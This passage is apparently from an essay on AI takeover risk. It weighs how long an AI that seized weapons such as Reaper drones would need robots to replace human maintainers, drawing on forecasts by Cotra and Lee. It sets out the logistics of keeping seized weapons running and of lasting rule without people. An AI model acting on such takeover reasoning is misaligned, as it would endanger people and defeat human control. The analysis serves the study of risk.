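The sceptical argument depends on *R*, the time an AI would need after seizing weapons to build machines that could do the maintainers' work. Cotra and Lee instead forecast the year in which such machines will exist. If Cotra is right and an AI seizes a force in 2037, *R* could be close to zero, because the robots would already be in the factories. If it seizes one now, *R* could be longer than ten years, because her forecast assumes that companies keep investing and human engineers keep working, and a war over the seized weapons might stop both.

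The forecasts are also about a much harder task than keeping seized weapons usable. Keeping 20 Reapers operating for six months takes fuel, missiles, spare parts, some electricity, and a few dozen maintainers or equally capable robots. It doesn't require quartz mines or chip factories, because the existing chips will last. Robots that could do this work might appear years before self-sufficient AI, so even if Lee's median forecast of 50 years is right, captured drones may not need human mechanics for that long. The forecasts are much more relevant to lasting rule, because an AI that meant to stay in power without people would eventually have to replace everything it used.

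Both forecasts are judgments. Lee described his as a strong intuition from reporting on robots and said it was hard to put a number on it. Cotra's rests partly on expecting big increases in general intelligence. She also thinks it is hard to rule out a second route, through nanotechnology instead of humanoid robots. Because these two informed forecasts differ by decades, a military planner can't use them to choose a year to prepare for.

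Cotra and Lee both describe evidence that would change their estimates. Both want to track how many humanoid robots companies make and how good the robots are. Cotra would also chart progress in robotic hands and count the tasks that people still do in chip factories and power plants. She would lengthen her estimate for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years. Lee would shorten his if cheap, even mediocre, humanoids spread quickly. If robotics advanced while few companies bought humanoids, he would take that as a sign that specialised machines were doing 95 to 99 percent of each job and leaving people with the rest.
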